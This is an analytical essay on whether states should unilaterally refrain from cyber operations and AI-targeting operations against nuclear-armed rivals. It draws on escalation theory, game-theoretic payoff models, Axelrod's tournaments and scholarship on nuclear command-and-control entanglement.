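# Unilateral restraint in cyber and AI operations: whether a state should hold back when its rivals do not

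## What restraint, reciprocity and escalation mean

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to forgo an operation it could carry out, whether or not its rivals do the same. The idea is older than computers, but much of the recent argument about it concerns intrusions into computer networks that run power grids, control nuclear weapons or, lately, are used by a rival to build artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these intrusions could turn a limited confrontation into a much larger one. Several governments now speak openly of offensive cyber operations. *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the general commanding Britain's National Cyber Force answered "Absolutely" when asked whether it was conducting them.

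Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis. Troops are on alert, but nobody has fired. Months ago A's intelligence service broke into one of B's military networks, and B has not noticed. The network carries orders to B's conventional forces, and A is not sure whether it also carries orders to B's nuclear forces. A can disrupt the network, stay inside and only watch, or leave. Whatever A does, B will go on hacking A.

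A's doubt about the nuclear orders is realistic. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning of attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Parts of it often serve non-nuclear forces too. Acton (2020) writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that the United States has several communication and early-warning systems that serve both, and that China and Russia may have them as well but are less open about it. Every nuclear power except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can deliver both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, and the two sets of networks may be connected through any of these.

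### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. This definition is taken almost unchanged from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues for the US Air Force. By this definition, heavier bombing is not escalation if both sides regard it as more of the same, but a single missile can be if one side sees it as a significant change. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because they suited the job. Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before, took them for a major step up. Sometimes a side does not know where its own threshold lies until somebody crosses it. If one state disrupts another's network, it may therefore escalate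 the conflict without meaning to.

Strategists distinguish between vertical and horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense through new kinds of weapons or targets, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation expands the conflict geographically, as Iraq tried to do in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel, which had stayed out of the Gulf War. In A's crisis, B might respond to a disrupted network vertically, by sending its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases, or horizontally, by striking a port in a third country where A keeps ships. RAND adds a third type, political escalation, in which a state enlarges its war aims or drops rules that protect civilians. It concedes that many cases fit more than one type.

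Healey and Jervis (2020) explain in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that, among writers on cyber conflict, horizontal escalation has come to mean a worsening within cyberspace, and vertical escalation a move out of cyberspace to lethal force. If B replied to A by blacking out A's cities with malware, the attack would be horizontal escalation in this new sense but vertical in the old one. The old sense is better because it applies to both bombs and malware, and writers can simply say when a conflict spreads beyond cyberspace.

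How a state comes to cross a threshold matters more for policy than the direction in which it escalates. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses the threshold more or less on purpose, hoping to gain by it. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to cripple the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than German leaders had expected.

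Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not intend the action as an escalation. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and kept going north. Washington considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Beijing had tried to warn against the advance, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. China then sent in its army, and the war lasted two more years. Historians long supposed that the advance towards the Yalu, the river on China's border, had provoked Beijing. Later work in Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

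Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The error thus led to two deliberate decisions, which is a common pattern. A RAND study questions the usual picture of an escalation ladder, partly because climbing a ladder is deliberate and escalation can be accidental. It instead compares escalation to a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

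A might shut down B's network knowing how B will take it. It might shut the network down to cut off B's tank divisions, unaware that the missile brigades use it too. Or A's software might spread into a nuclear network that A never meant to touch. Acton counts that last case as inadvertent too, using the term for any escalation from operations or threats not meant to escalate. This broad definition is useful for weighing what A risks by acting. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, defines the terms more narrowly and for nuclear weapons only. Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that grows out of a conventional war, typically because one side misreads a conventional attack. Accidental use is a launch that no state chose, for example after a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism.

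The difference matters for restraint because threats work only against deliberate escalation. A state that does not know a threshold exists cannot decide against crossing it, so it needs to learn of the threshold before a warning can work. A state that only suspects a threshold, as A does, can also avoid it.

### Spying and attacking

An offensive cyber operation disrupts, alters or destroys a rival's data or systems, while cyber espionage only collects information. *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, a chapter of a 2009 US study from the National Academies, illustrates the difference with two viruses. One erases the hard disk of any machine it infects, and the other searches the disk for credit card numbers and emails them to the virus's owner. The study calls both "cyber offensive operations", a label that many later writers reserve for attacks.

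The target of an attack does not have to be military. In October 2026 hackers altered the defrosting controls of refrigerators and freezers at more than 700 retail sites in France. They ruined large stocks of food and caused fires in at least 15 places, according to Matthews. France blames a unit affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

Cyber espionage and cyberattack use nearly the same techniques and differ only in the payload. Each needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, the next chapter of that study, illustrates these with a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way of reaching the cabinet, which is harder on the International Space Station than in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does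 once the drawer is open, which is copying the papers in espionage and changing or burning them in an attack.

When A is inside B's network reading the traffic, it already has two of the three things an attack requires. Spying also helps A get the third, because, as Acton points out, sophisticated malware generally has to be tailored to its target, which takes detailed knowledge of the network. A can even plant attack code in peacetime and leave it switched off until a war. While the code is off, it does not impair B's network, so by the definition above A has not yet attacked. B is unlikely to find that reassuring if it discovers the code, and it may mistake even plain espionage for an attack.

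However, if A uses its spying access to attack, it risks losing that access. An attack often reveals the intruder, and once B notices that something is wrong, it will look for the hole. After B closes it, A can no longer watch. A also can't properly rehearse the attack, because it can't learn what code written for B's network will do there by running it elsewhere, and a simulation is only as good as A's knowledge of the original. If A leaves the network, B may repair the flaw in the meantime and A may not get back in.

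### What counts as restraint

A state that considered a network as a target but did nothing has not necessarily shown restraint. It may have had no way in, in which case it gave up nothing by staying out, even if it talks of responsibility. Whether a state could have acted is harder to check for malware than for bombers, since the state itself may not know whether its code would have worked.

A may have held back because of B's threats. RAND defines deterrence as convincing a state that acting will leave it worse off than not acting, whether by threatening punishment, making the action look futile or rewarding the state for leaving things as they are. If B has sworn to answer any intrusion with missiles, and A would otherwise go ahead, B has deterred A. The line between deterrence and restraint is blurred, because some of the best reasons for restraint also concern what B might do. Acton,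 for example, wants states to be wary of operations against nuclear networks because a frightened target may react badly. But that reason holds even if B has threatened nothing and would much rather not react.

Conditional restraint is an offer to stop for as long as the rival stops. It depends on reciprocity, which means that the rival answers restraint with restraint, by agreement or by its own choice. If A held back on those terms and B behaved as described, A would be back in the network by the next morning. A's restraint can be unconditional even if A hopes that B will one day follow its example, as long as A would keep holding back without that hope.

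A binding agreement goes further and puts obligations on both sides, so a breach by one ordinarily gives the other grounds to withdraw. Acton discusses a possible promise among nuclear powers not to launch any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems. Inspectors could not verify it the way they verify missile counts. Acton thinks it might hold anyway, because a state tempted to cheat would risk the other side finding the intrusion and replying in kind. Such an agreement relies on reciprocity and has to be negotiated, whereas a state can adopt unilateral restraint immediately and without anyone else's consent.

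Restraint also varies in how public it is. It may be only a private habit, with A's officials turning down such proposals or referring them to superiors. Acton recommends a similar practice for the United States, with the president personally deciding on any operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces. B cannot see this kind of restraint, so it is not reassured. A declared policy is a public commitment, such as a no-first-use pledge, in which a state promises not to be the first to use a given weapon or kind of attack. B may not believe the commitment, but A risks its reputation by breaking it.

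A shared norm exists when several states keep to the same rule and expect one another to do so. It can develop without any state declaring it. Healey and Jervis cite a "de facto norm" under which states have stayed well short of full-scale strategic cyber warfare. The phrase "restraint norm" covers both a standing rule that one state imposes on itself and one that several share, but only the shared kind involves reciprocity. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that most governments say little publicly about how they conduct offensive cyber operations because they fear giving opponents an advantage or tying themselves to red lines.

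### Two meanings of "AI-targeting operations"

The phrase can refer to AI as the thing under attack or as the thing that picks the target. An operation against AI is sabotage or attack aimed at a rival's models, training runs, data centres or military AI systems. For instance, A's hackers get into the data centre where B is training a new model and quietly corrupt the run. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening such sabotage.)

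In AI-selected targeting, the attacker uses its own AI to find, rank or choose what to attack, with or without human approval of each strike. A's software might propose an order in which to hit B's radar stations, and an officer might check every item on the list or none. A single operation can involve both AI-selected targeting and sabotage of a rival's AI, if a program chooses which of B's data centres to disable. But renouncing one does not commit a state to renouncing the other, so A could renounce sabotage of B's AI and still let software choose its bombing targets.

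### The question

The question is whether a state that refrains is better off than if it had acted, given that its rival will not reciprocate. For A, this means comparing a future in which it refrains with one in which it acts, where B keeps hacking in both. A world in which both sides stop is not a relevant comparison, because B has ruled it out. Comparing A with B doesn't answer the question either, because A may come out of the crisis knowing less than B and still have done better than it would have by acting.

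Under this condition, B will break into A's systems whatever A does, but its other actions may still depend on A's. Whether B moves its missiles tonight, for example, may well depend on what it finds in its own network. If B did not react to A's conduct, A would gain little from restraint beyond saved effort and a tool it can still use later. Persistent engagement, US Cyber Command's approach since 2018, rests on a different expectation, that continuously contesting rivals will lead them to back off.

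A also has three options, so it has to decide whether to give up disruption and then whether to give up watching as well. The answers may differ, because A can learn things from inside the network without disrupting anything. It might learn that B is not preparing a nuclear launch, which is about the most useful thing it could know in a crisis.

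## When holding back pays even if the rival does not

The argument for unilateral restraint has four premises:

1. The operation raises the chance of a grave escalation.
2. The state that carries it out would suffer from the escalation too.
3. The expected loss, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by the added chance of it, exceeds the benefit that the state gives up by refraining. That benefit includes any harm from the rival that the operation would have prevented.
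4. No safer means offers the same benefit at less risk.

A fifth premise is that the rival may respond by holding back too. Anyone who accepts it has another reason for restraint, but the argument works without it.

The first premise concerns only the risk added by the operation. Acton describes a route to escalation that A can't block by holding back, in which a third party breaks into the rival's network and the rival blames A. This possibility gives A a reason to refrain only if A's own operations make the rival quicker to blame it. Acton still counts unilateral restraint among the measures that could reduce the danger in the short term.

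The second premise gives even a selfish state a reason to care. Two nuclear-armed rivals can disagree about everything else and still both want to avoid a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* treats conflict and common interest as parts of a single structure. In a later preface, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and arms control who had always thought of the two as separate things that happened to coexist.

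The fourth premise rules out a safer substitute to make the test a hard one for restraint. If A had a substitute, it would lose only the difference in benefit by refraining, rather than the whole benefit. Substitutes do exist for some purposes. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, point out that one of the steepest drops in hostile cyber activity followed political pressure rather than a military operation. In 2013 the Obama administration made Chinese theft of intellectual property central to its dealings with Beijing, and China later cut such theft drastically. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States harden its own systems and share intelligence instead of striking great powers pre-emptively. Those measures would replace an operation meant to protect A's networks, but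 not one meant to slow the rival's tanks.

### A model with two states

Suppose that A and its rival each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to carry out an operation. The operation brings the state that runs it a benefit B. (State B is simply "the rival" from here on, so that the letter can stand for the benefit.) It costs the other state X. It also adds a probability p of an escalation in which each state loses L. A's payoffs are:

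- 0 if both refrain
- B − pL if only A acts
- −X − pL if only the rival acts
- B − X − 2pL if both act

The rival's payoffs mirror these. The 2p is approximate, because two independent chances of p combine to slightly less, but the difference is negligible when p is small.

If the rival refrains, A gains B − pL by acting. If the rival acts, A's gain from acting is (B − X − 2pL) − (−X − pL), which is also B − pL. X drops out because the rival's operation hurts A equally whether or not A acts too. So if pL exceeds B, refraining is A's dominant strategy, meaning that A does better to refrain whatever the rival does.

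If B exceeds pL, acting is the dominant strategy for both states. When both act, each gets B − X − 2pL. If B is less than X + 2pL, this payoff is negative, and both would have been better off refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both inform than if both keep quiet. If B exceeds X + 2pL, both states prefer both acting to both refraining. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this deadlock, since the two have nothing to gain from a deal.

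With B = 15, X = 5 and L = 10,000, three values of p produce the three cases. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.

| p | Both refrain | Only A acts | Only the rival acts | Both act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 | A should refrain regardless |
| 0.1% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.01% | 0 | 14 | −6 | 8 | Deadlock |

At 0.2%, the expected loss from one operation is 20, more than the benefit of 15. If the rival acts and A refrains, A ends up at −25 and the rival at −5. A does much worse than its rival but is still right to refrain, because acting would have left it at −30.

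A rival with the same payoffs as A would refrain too. If it keeps hacking, it must expect a larger benefit or a smaller risk than A does, or it has miscalculated. A doesn't need to know which, because holding back still pays for A in each case.

The premises about prevented harm and safer means can be added to this calculation. If A's operation would also stop 3 of the 5 units of damage that the rival is about to do, its benefit rises to 18, still short of 20. If it would stop all 5, A would break even. Suppose instead that diplomatic pressure would bring A 12 of the original 15 at no risk. A then gives up only 3 by not hacking, so refraining is best once p exceeds 0.03%, and unilateral restraint also pays in the middle row of the table.

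The result depends heavily on L. If B and X stay the same but the worst plausible outcome is a loss of 100, perhaps from a round of sanctions and retaliatory hacking, all three probabilities lead to deadlock. Even at 0.2%, the expected loss from one operation is only 0.2, against a benefit of 15. Refraining is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only if p exceeds 15%, compared with 0.15% when L was 10,000. So a rule that makes sense for a nuclear command network may be pointless for a server that hosts propaganda.

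In the crisis, A doesn't know which kind of network it is in. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the network carries nuclear orders, and the loss would be 10,000 in that case and 100 otherwise, the average loss is 1,090. A should refrain if it thinks the chance of escalation is above about 1.4%.

### Reciprocity and Axelrod's tournaments

In the middle row, A loses 5 whenever it refrains, whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint would still be better for both than mutual hacking, and if the same two states face the choice repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

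Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had fourteen entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. For the second tournament, with 63 strategies, Axelrod hid the length of the matches so that nobody could write a program to defect in the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to several traits: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperating as soon as its opponent does, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

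In the middle row of the model, if A acts against a tit-for-tat rival, it gains 5 now and loses 15 in the next round, when the rival retaliates. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if A cares about the next round at least a third as much as about this one.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so it might have won Axelrod's original run with different random numbers. The mix of entries also suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it.

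Then Knight and colleagues added noise, flipping each intended move with a probability of 1%. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two keep alternating defections until another error interrupts them. In the middle row, each state would alternate between 5 and −15, averaging −5 per round instead of the 0 it would have had without the error. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses two fixes. A generous version of tit-for-tat lets some defections pass, and a contrite version accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. The generous version does well against players who have not adapted to noise, and the contrite version does better against players who have.

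An error rate of 1% is probably optimistic for cyber operations. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) distinguish three errors a defender can make. It can miss an attack. For more than a year, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence or internal sabotage while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking the country's uranium centrifuges. It can blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon traced a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Or it can see an attack where there is none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but it was a simulation by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

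With errors like these, A can't reliably punish a rival for acting, and the rival can't reliably reward A for holding back. In their mathematical model, Baliga and colleagues find that a state able to commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less when the culprit is especially unclear. They also find that one aggressive attacker encourages others to attack, because it draws suspicion away from them.

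Even when both sides see a move clearly, they may interpret it differently. Healey and Snyder think tit-for-tat fits cyber conflict badly because each government considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. The US military might not respond to an ordinary Chinese spying operation, while the Justice Department indicts the hackers. Beijing might even treat embarrassing American press stories about its leaders as a hostile move. Oye adds that a government may understand reciprocity but be unable to practise it because some agency or industry resists every change of policy.

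All this weakens conditional restraint, and therefore the case for holding back in the middle row. In the top row, A does not need to detect, attribute or interpret the rival's actions.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

In the model, A's operation adds the same risk whether or not the rival is also acting. That assumption is doubtful, and changing it can produce a different game.

Suppose one operation carries a 0.1% risk of escalation but two together carry 0.3%, because each government is already alarmed by the other's intrusion. If the rival refrains, A gains 5 by acting, as before. If the rival acts, A's operation adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 20 for a benefit of 15, so A should refrain. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Neither has a dominant strategy. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game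 Theory* advises a driver to do the opposite of what the other is likely to do. In chicken, then, a state does better by holding back because its rival does not. If the game is repeated, however, a driver may refuse to swerve today so that the other will swerve tomorrow, as Oye notes, and a state that always gives way may invite more operations.

Suppose instead that one operation carries a 0.2% risk and two together carry 0.3%, because the first creates most of the risk. If the rival refrains, A should refrain too, since acting would bring 15 at an expected cost of 20. But if the rival is certain to act, A's operation adds only 0.1%, an expected cost of 10, so A should act as well. The game is now a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay in position, but lose it if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under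 the Security Dilemma*, stresses that the hunters all prefer the stag. They may still end up with rabbits, because each will stay only if he trusts the others to stay. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Chicken seems the better model for a nuclear crisis, in which a government already under attack has more reason to read a second intrusion as preparation for war. Peacetime seems closer to the stag hunt, because large states are constantly hacking one another and one more operation may add little. Scholars disagree even about which game describes the nuclear standoff. The political theorist S. M. Amadae writes that Schelling modelled it as a prisoner's dilemma, while the Norton primer says nuclear crises are usually thought of as chicken.

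Jervis also explains why some states can wait before acting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could ignore small disturbances on the Continent and stop an aggressor once its intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to intervene early. A state whose hospitals and power grid can survive a cyberattack is in something like Britain's position. Sound defences reduce the harm that a pre-emptive operation would prevent, so the state loses less by holding back.

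Planners can also fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Pulling punches

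Martin Libicki's *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace*, written around 2010 when he was at RAND, deals mainly with how hard a state should hit back after a cyberattack on its economy. It lists five considerations. The retaliation has to hurt enough to make the attacker think again. It should also fit the story the state tells about itself, respect the norms of conflict, avoid provoking something worse, and be easy to apologise for, or even undo, in case the state has hit the wrong party.

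Deterrence is usually a reason to hit harder, but Libicki doubts that it always is. The prospect of the next blow deters an attacker, and a cyberattack shows the target which flaws to repair. A light attack through well-known flaws keeps the better ones in reserve and is less likely to make the target angry rather than afraid.

Hitting back also achieves less than it would in a ground war. A state that does not resist an invasion may cease to exist, but a cyberattack is more like a raid, and its effects are mostly temporary. Retaliation in cyberspace also cannot disarm the attacker, because the hackers and their knowledge of their targets survive it. In the model, B is often small. Libicki makes an exception for an attacker that is testing how much it can get away with, since it may take restraint for weakness and go further. If the attack was made by mistake, carried out by a rogue faction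 or meant to settle an old score, the attacker may be relieved that the target does not retaliate.

Libicki worries more about escalation thresholds than about stray malware. A planner may know exactly what an operation will do but not what would make the rival escalate. Libicki concludes that if the likelihood of escalation and the harm it would cause are both significant, the only lesson may be to "do nothing in that domain". He suggests that an attacker that wants to keep a crisis small should spare early-warning systems and the networks that control weapons, because an attack on them looks like the opening of a war. Once a war has begun, he would relax the limits, and he presumes that air-defence radars, for example, are acceptable targets.

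Some of the essay is dated. When Libicki wrote it, nobody had died from a cyberattack as far as anyone knew, and he saw little sign that even an all-out one would do more harm than a good-sized hurricane. That estimate keeps L low for ordinary networks, but it is little help in judging an attack on a nuclear command network, where the danger comes from how the other side reacts.

He also shows why mutual limits are hard to draw. Suppose two states agree, for safety, not to hack dam controls. If one gets its electricity from hydropower and the other from coal, the agreement protects only the first state's power supply.

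### Testing the assumptions

Nobody knows p for an intrusion into a nuclear network, but it is probably very small. With L at 10,000, refraining is best if p is above 0.15%, and deadlock begins below 0.05%, so a small difference in p can change which of the three cases applies. Such small probabilities are hard to distinguish from experience. To rule out a risk of 0.15% with 95% confidence, A would need about 2,000 comparable operations without escalation, and far fewer have probably targeted nuclear command networks. There have been many more cyber operations overall, but most had a much smaller L.

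A state that doesn't know p should use its average estimate, which can be far higher than its best guess. Suppose A is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 2%, because the network may be more sensitive than it looks. The average is 0.209%, so A should refrain, even though it thinks the risk is probably trivial. This reasoning is convincing only where somebody can explain how the operation would lead to the escalation. Without that limit, it would forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a chain of events that ends in nuclear war.

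The rival's behaviour can also make p negative. Libicki recalls that around 1960 American spy satellites calmed exaggerated fears of Soviet strength, and A's spying might do the same. Disruption could also reduce the risk. If A believes there is a 1% chance that the rival is about to launch, and that disrupting the network would prevent a launch one time in four, acting removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.2 points it adds in the top row of the table. A would then act even if B were zero. But A would be guessing the 1% in the middle of a crisis, and the rival may be making the same guess about A.

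Leaders may also discount L. Oye expects political leaders in their last term to care less about the future than those who hope for re-election. If code planted today brings praise at once but the rival may not find it for five years, one government gets the benefit and a later one may face the danger. In the top row, a leader who counts less than three-quarters of the expected loss will act, although the country still bears all of it. Discounting also weakens reciprocity. In the middle row, reciprocity fails if leaders give the next round less than a third of the weight they give this one. But discounting can favour restraint when the benefit also lies in the future, as with access that a state is saving for a war.

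The model fails most badly if A cares about its position relative to the rival. In the top row, acting alone leaves A at −5 and the rival at −25. A state that cares only about the gap will therefore act, and L doesn't affect its choice because both sides lose the same amount. A state that also cares about its own losses will act if it values each unit the rival loses at more than a fifth of a unit of its own. At exactly a fifth, it breaks even.

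Healey and Snyder distinguish a balanced competition, in which each side wants as much benefit as it can get, from a competition for dominance. In a balanced competition, a state may avoid escalation simply because it expects escalating to do it more harm than good. Rivals who want dominance are likely to take more risks before either gives in. American officials have increasingly spoken of dominance, and the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

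Measuring gains relative to a rival makes sense for trade secrets or military access, where one side's loss can be the other's advantage. It makes much less sense for a nuclear war, which would hardly seem acceptable to A just because its rival suffered equally. If A counts the rival's ordinary losses as its own gains but does not treat L that way, acting is worth at most 15 + 5 = 20 to A. At a risk of 0.2%, that only just covers the expected loss.

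## How an operation can be mistaken for something worse

The single number p in the model covers a series of events. A does something it considers modest, the rival discovers it and concludes that A is trying to disable its nuclear deterrent, and the rival then does something dangerous. Nobody has seen the whole series happen. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast interview, Jacquelyn Schneider says that no known cyberattack has had nuclear effects and no cyber threat has led a state to use nuclear weapons. The case for restraint therefore depends on how plausible each step is.

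### Use it or lose it

A state can deter a nuclear attack only if it could still strike back afterwards. If it thinks a rival is about to destroy its missiles, or cut them off from its leaders, it may feel pressure to use them before it loses them. Strategists call this crisis instability. Acton thinks a state in this position might try to disarm its opponent first, but would more likely use nuclear weapons in a limited way to terrify the opponent into backing down. Or it might only issue nuclear threats or send mobile missiles out of their bases. Either step could make nuclear use more likely later.

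The rival's fear doesn't have to be well founded. The United States openly plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. Hacking could help with both. Stolen data might show where mobile missiles are hiding, and a disrupted network might delay the order to fire them. Acton considers a "kill switch" for a whole nuclear command system fanciful, since states probably run several overlapping systems and could fall back on analogue or even non-electronic methods. He expects a "pause button" at best. But a pause would give A more time to hunt for missiles, and the rival has to guess how long a pause A can cause.

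The pressure varies between states. China and Russia already worry that the United States could disarm them. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the most dangerous pairing is a state with a small nuclear arsenal and weak cyber defences against a strong nuclear power with good hackers, such as North Korea against the United States.

The United States has little fear of being disarmed, but it could make a different mistake, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. If its early-warning system seemed to come under cyberattack during a conventional war with Russia, officials might think that Russia was blinding American missile defences before a nuclear strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems.

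### Spying that looks like an attack

Suppose state A only reads the traffic on a rival's network, looking for signs of a nuclear launch, and regards this as defensive. Then a crisis begins, and the rival's engineers search their systems more closely than usual and find A's software.

Even if the rival believes that A was only spying, it may worry that A will use the data to find its missiles. A satellite overhead raises the same worry. But Acton notes that a state hiding its missiles from satellites generally can't tell whether the camouflage is working, whereas a state that finds an intruder in its command network knows that some of its defences have failed. It may then fear that an attack is imminent.

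The rival may also not believe that A was only spying. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham 2020) examines this problem by looking at what the US military calls operational preparation of the environment, the reconnaissance and groundwork an attacker does inside a target's network before attacking. A state can develop a missile mostly on its own territory, but it has to prepare a serious cyberattack largely in the enemy's systems. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco before they attacked it. The hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 also did long reconnaissance, and some evidence suggests they originally came to spy. Attacks that only flood a system with traffic need no such preparation, but they do little damage.

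The rival can look for clues. An intruder in the controls of a power station is more likely to be preparing sabotage than gathering intelligence. In a military command network, however, A would have good reasons for both. A burst of messages between the malware and its operators could mean that an attack is close, or it could be routine. Even if the rival establishes that this software can only spy, A might send different software through the same hole until the rival finds and closes it.

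A can't easily reassure the rival either. If A admits which networks it has entered, the rival will cut off its access. If A promises that it will only watch, the rival has little reason to trust the promise, because A could change its mind and use the same access to attack.

Buchanan and Cunningham describe four reasons why a government might respond with force:

- It may want to act before it loses a network that its forces need.
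- It may take the intrusion as confirmation of the hostility it already suspects.
- Its leaders may be surprised and angry.
- Senior officials may not know how routine such intrusions are, and the specialists who do know may not be in the room.

The government might equally decide that the threat is bluster, or that it is serious but not worth a war.

Alarm at such intrusions is well documented. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers penetrated unclassified American networks in a case known as Moonlight Maze. The deputy defence secretary told Congress's intelligence committees that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

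A 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science notes that an intruder can switch from surveillance to attack by pressing a key, yet it considers surveillance unlikely to trigger a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese text that reconciled the two points. They suspect that Chinese strategists have overlooked the risk, but acknowledge that the strategists may have judged it manageable. They call their own findings tentative, and their conclusion that a misread intrusion might lead to the use of force is an inference, because when they wrote, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both built up their cyber forces. They also noted that Washington had a direct line to Moscow for cyber incidents but no equivalent line to Beijing for military cyber incidents.

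### Malware that spreads, and forces that share a network

In Acton's second mechanism, malware meant for the rival's tank divisions spreads to its missile brigades. The rival finds malicious code in its nuclear forces and has no reason to think it arrived by mistake.

Bombs also hit things by accident, but only things near the target, and planners can often estimate the odds. To estimate where malware might spread, A needs a map of the connections between networks, and it has no good way to check that the map is complete. Malware does spread beyond its targets. One case Schneider cites is a satellite hack on the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had victims far outside Ukraine. It is not publicly known whether malware has ever spread into a nuclear network.

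The risk of misreading an operation is greater when nuclear and conventional forces are mixed together, which specialists call entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives several examples. China's DF-26 missile reportedly accepts either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American satellites that watch for nuclear launches also alert defences against conventional missiles. Russian radars that warn of nuclear attack also track objects in space.

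Entanglement means that A can threaten the rival's deterrent even if no malware spreads beyond its target. A may deliberately attack a shared satellite or radar for a purely conventional reason. For instance, the United States might attack those Russian radars because they could help Russia shoot down American satellites. Russia would lose part of its nuclear warning system and might think that this was the aim.

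Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks" and expects new weapons to give states more reasons to carry them out. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider. If the United States deploys gliders with conventional warheads, Russia's warning satellites will become useful in a conventional war and therefore worth attacking. The danger also depends on how a state plans to retaliate. A state that intends to launch its missiles before incoming warheads land can't risk losing its warning system, while one that would wait until after the attack to retaliate has more time. In 2019 China appeared to be considering a move to launching before impact.

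A may also misread the rival's response. If A's attack frightens the rival into dispersing its mobile missiles only to protect them, A may mistake the move for preparations for a launch. Acton and colleagues raise this possibility even for China, which has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because foreign officials are sceptical of the pledge.

States could separate their nuclear and conventional forces, but they have reasons not to. Mixing them may help China deter attacks on its conventional missiles, since an attacker can't be sure of sparing the nuclear ones. For Russia, cost is a large obstacle to separation.

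### Blaming the wrong state, or a malfunction

Acton's third mechanism is the one A can't block by holding back, because a third state does the hacking. If A's rival finds the intruder during a crisis between them, A is the obvious suspect. Investigators usually become more accurate and confident with time, but the rival may feel it has to act at once. Such coincidences are plausible because several states often prepare for war against the same one. China, Russia and North Korea, for example, all have reasons to get into American nuclear systems.

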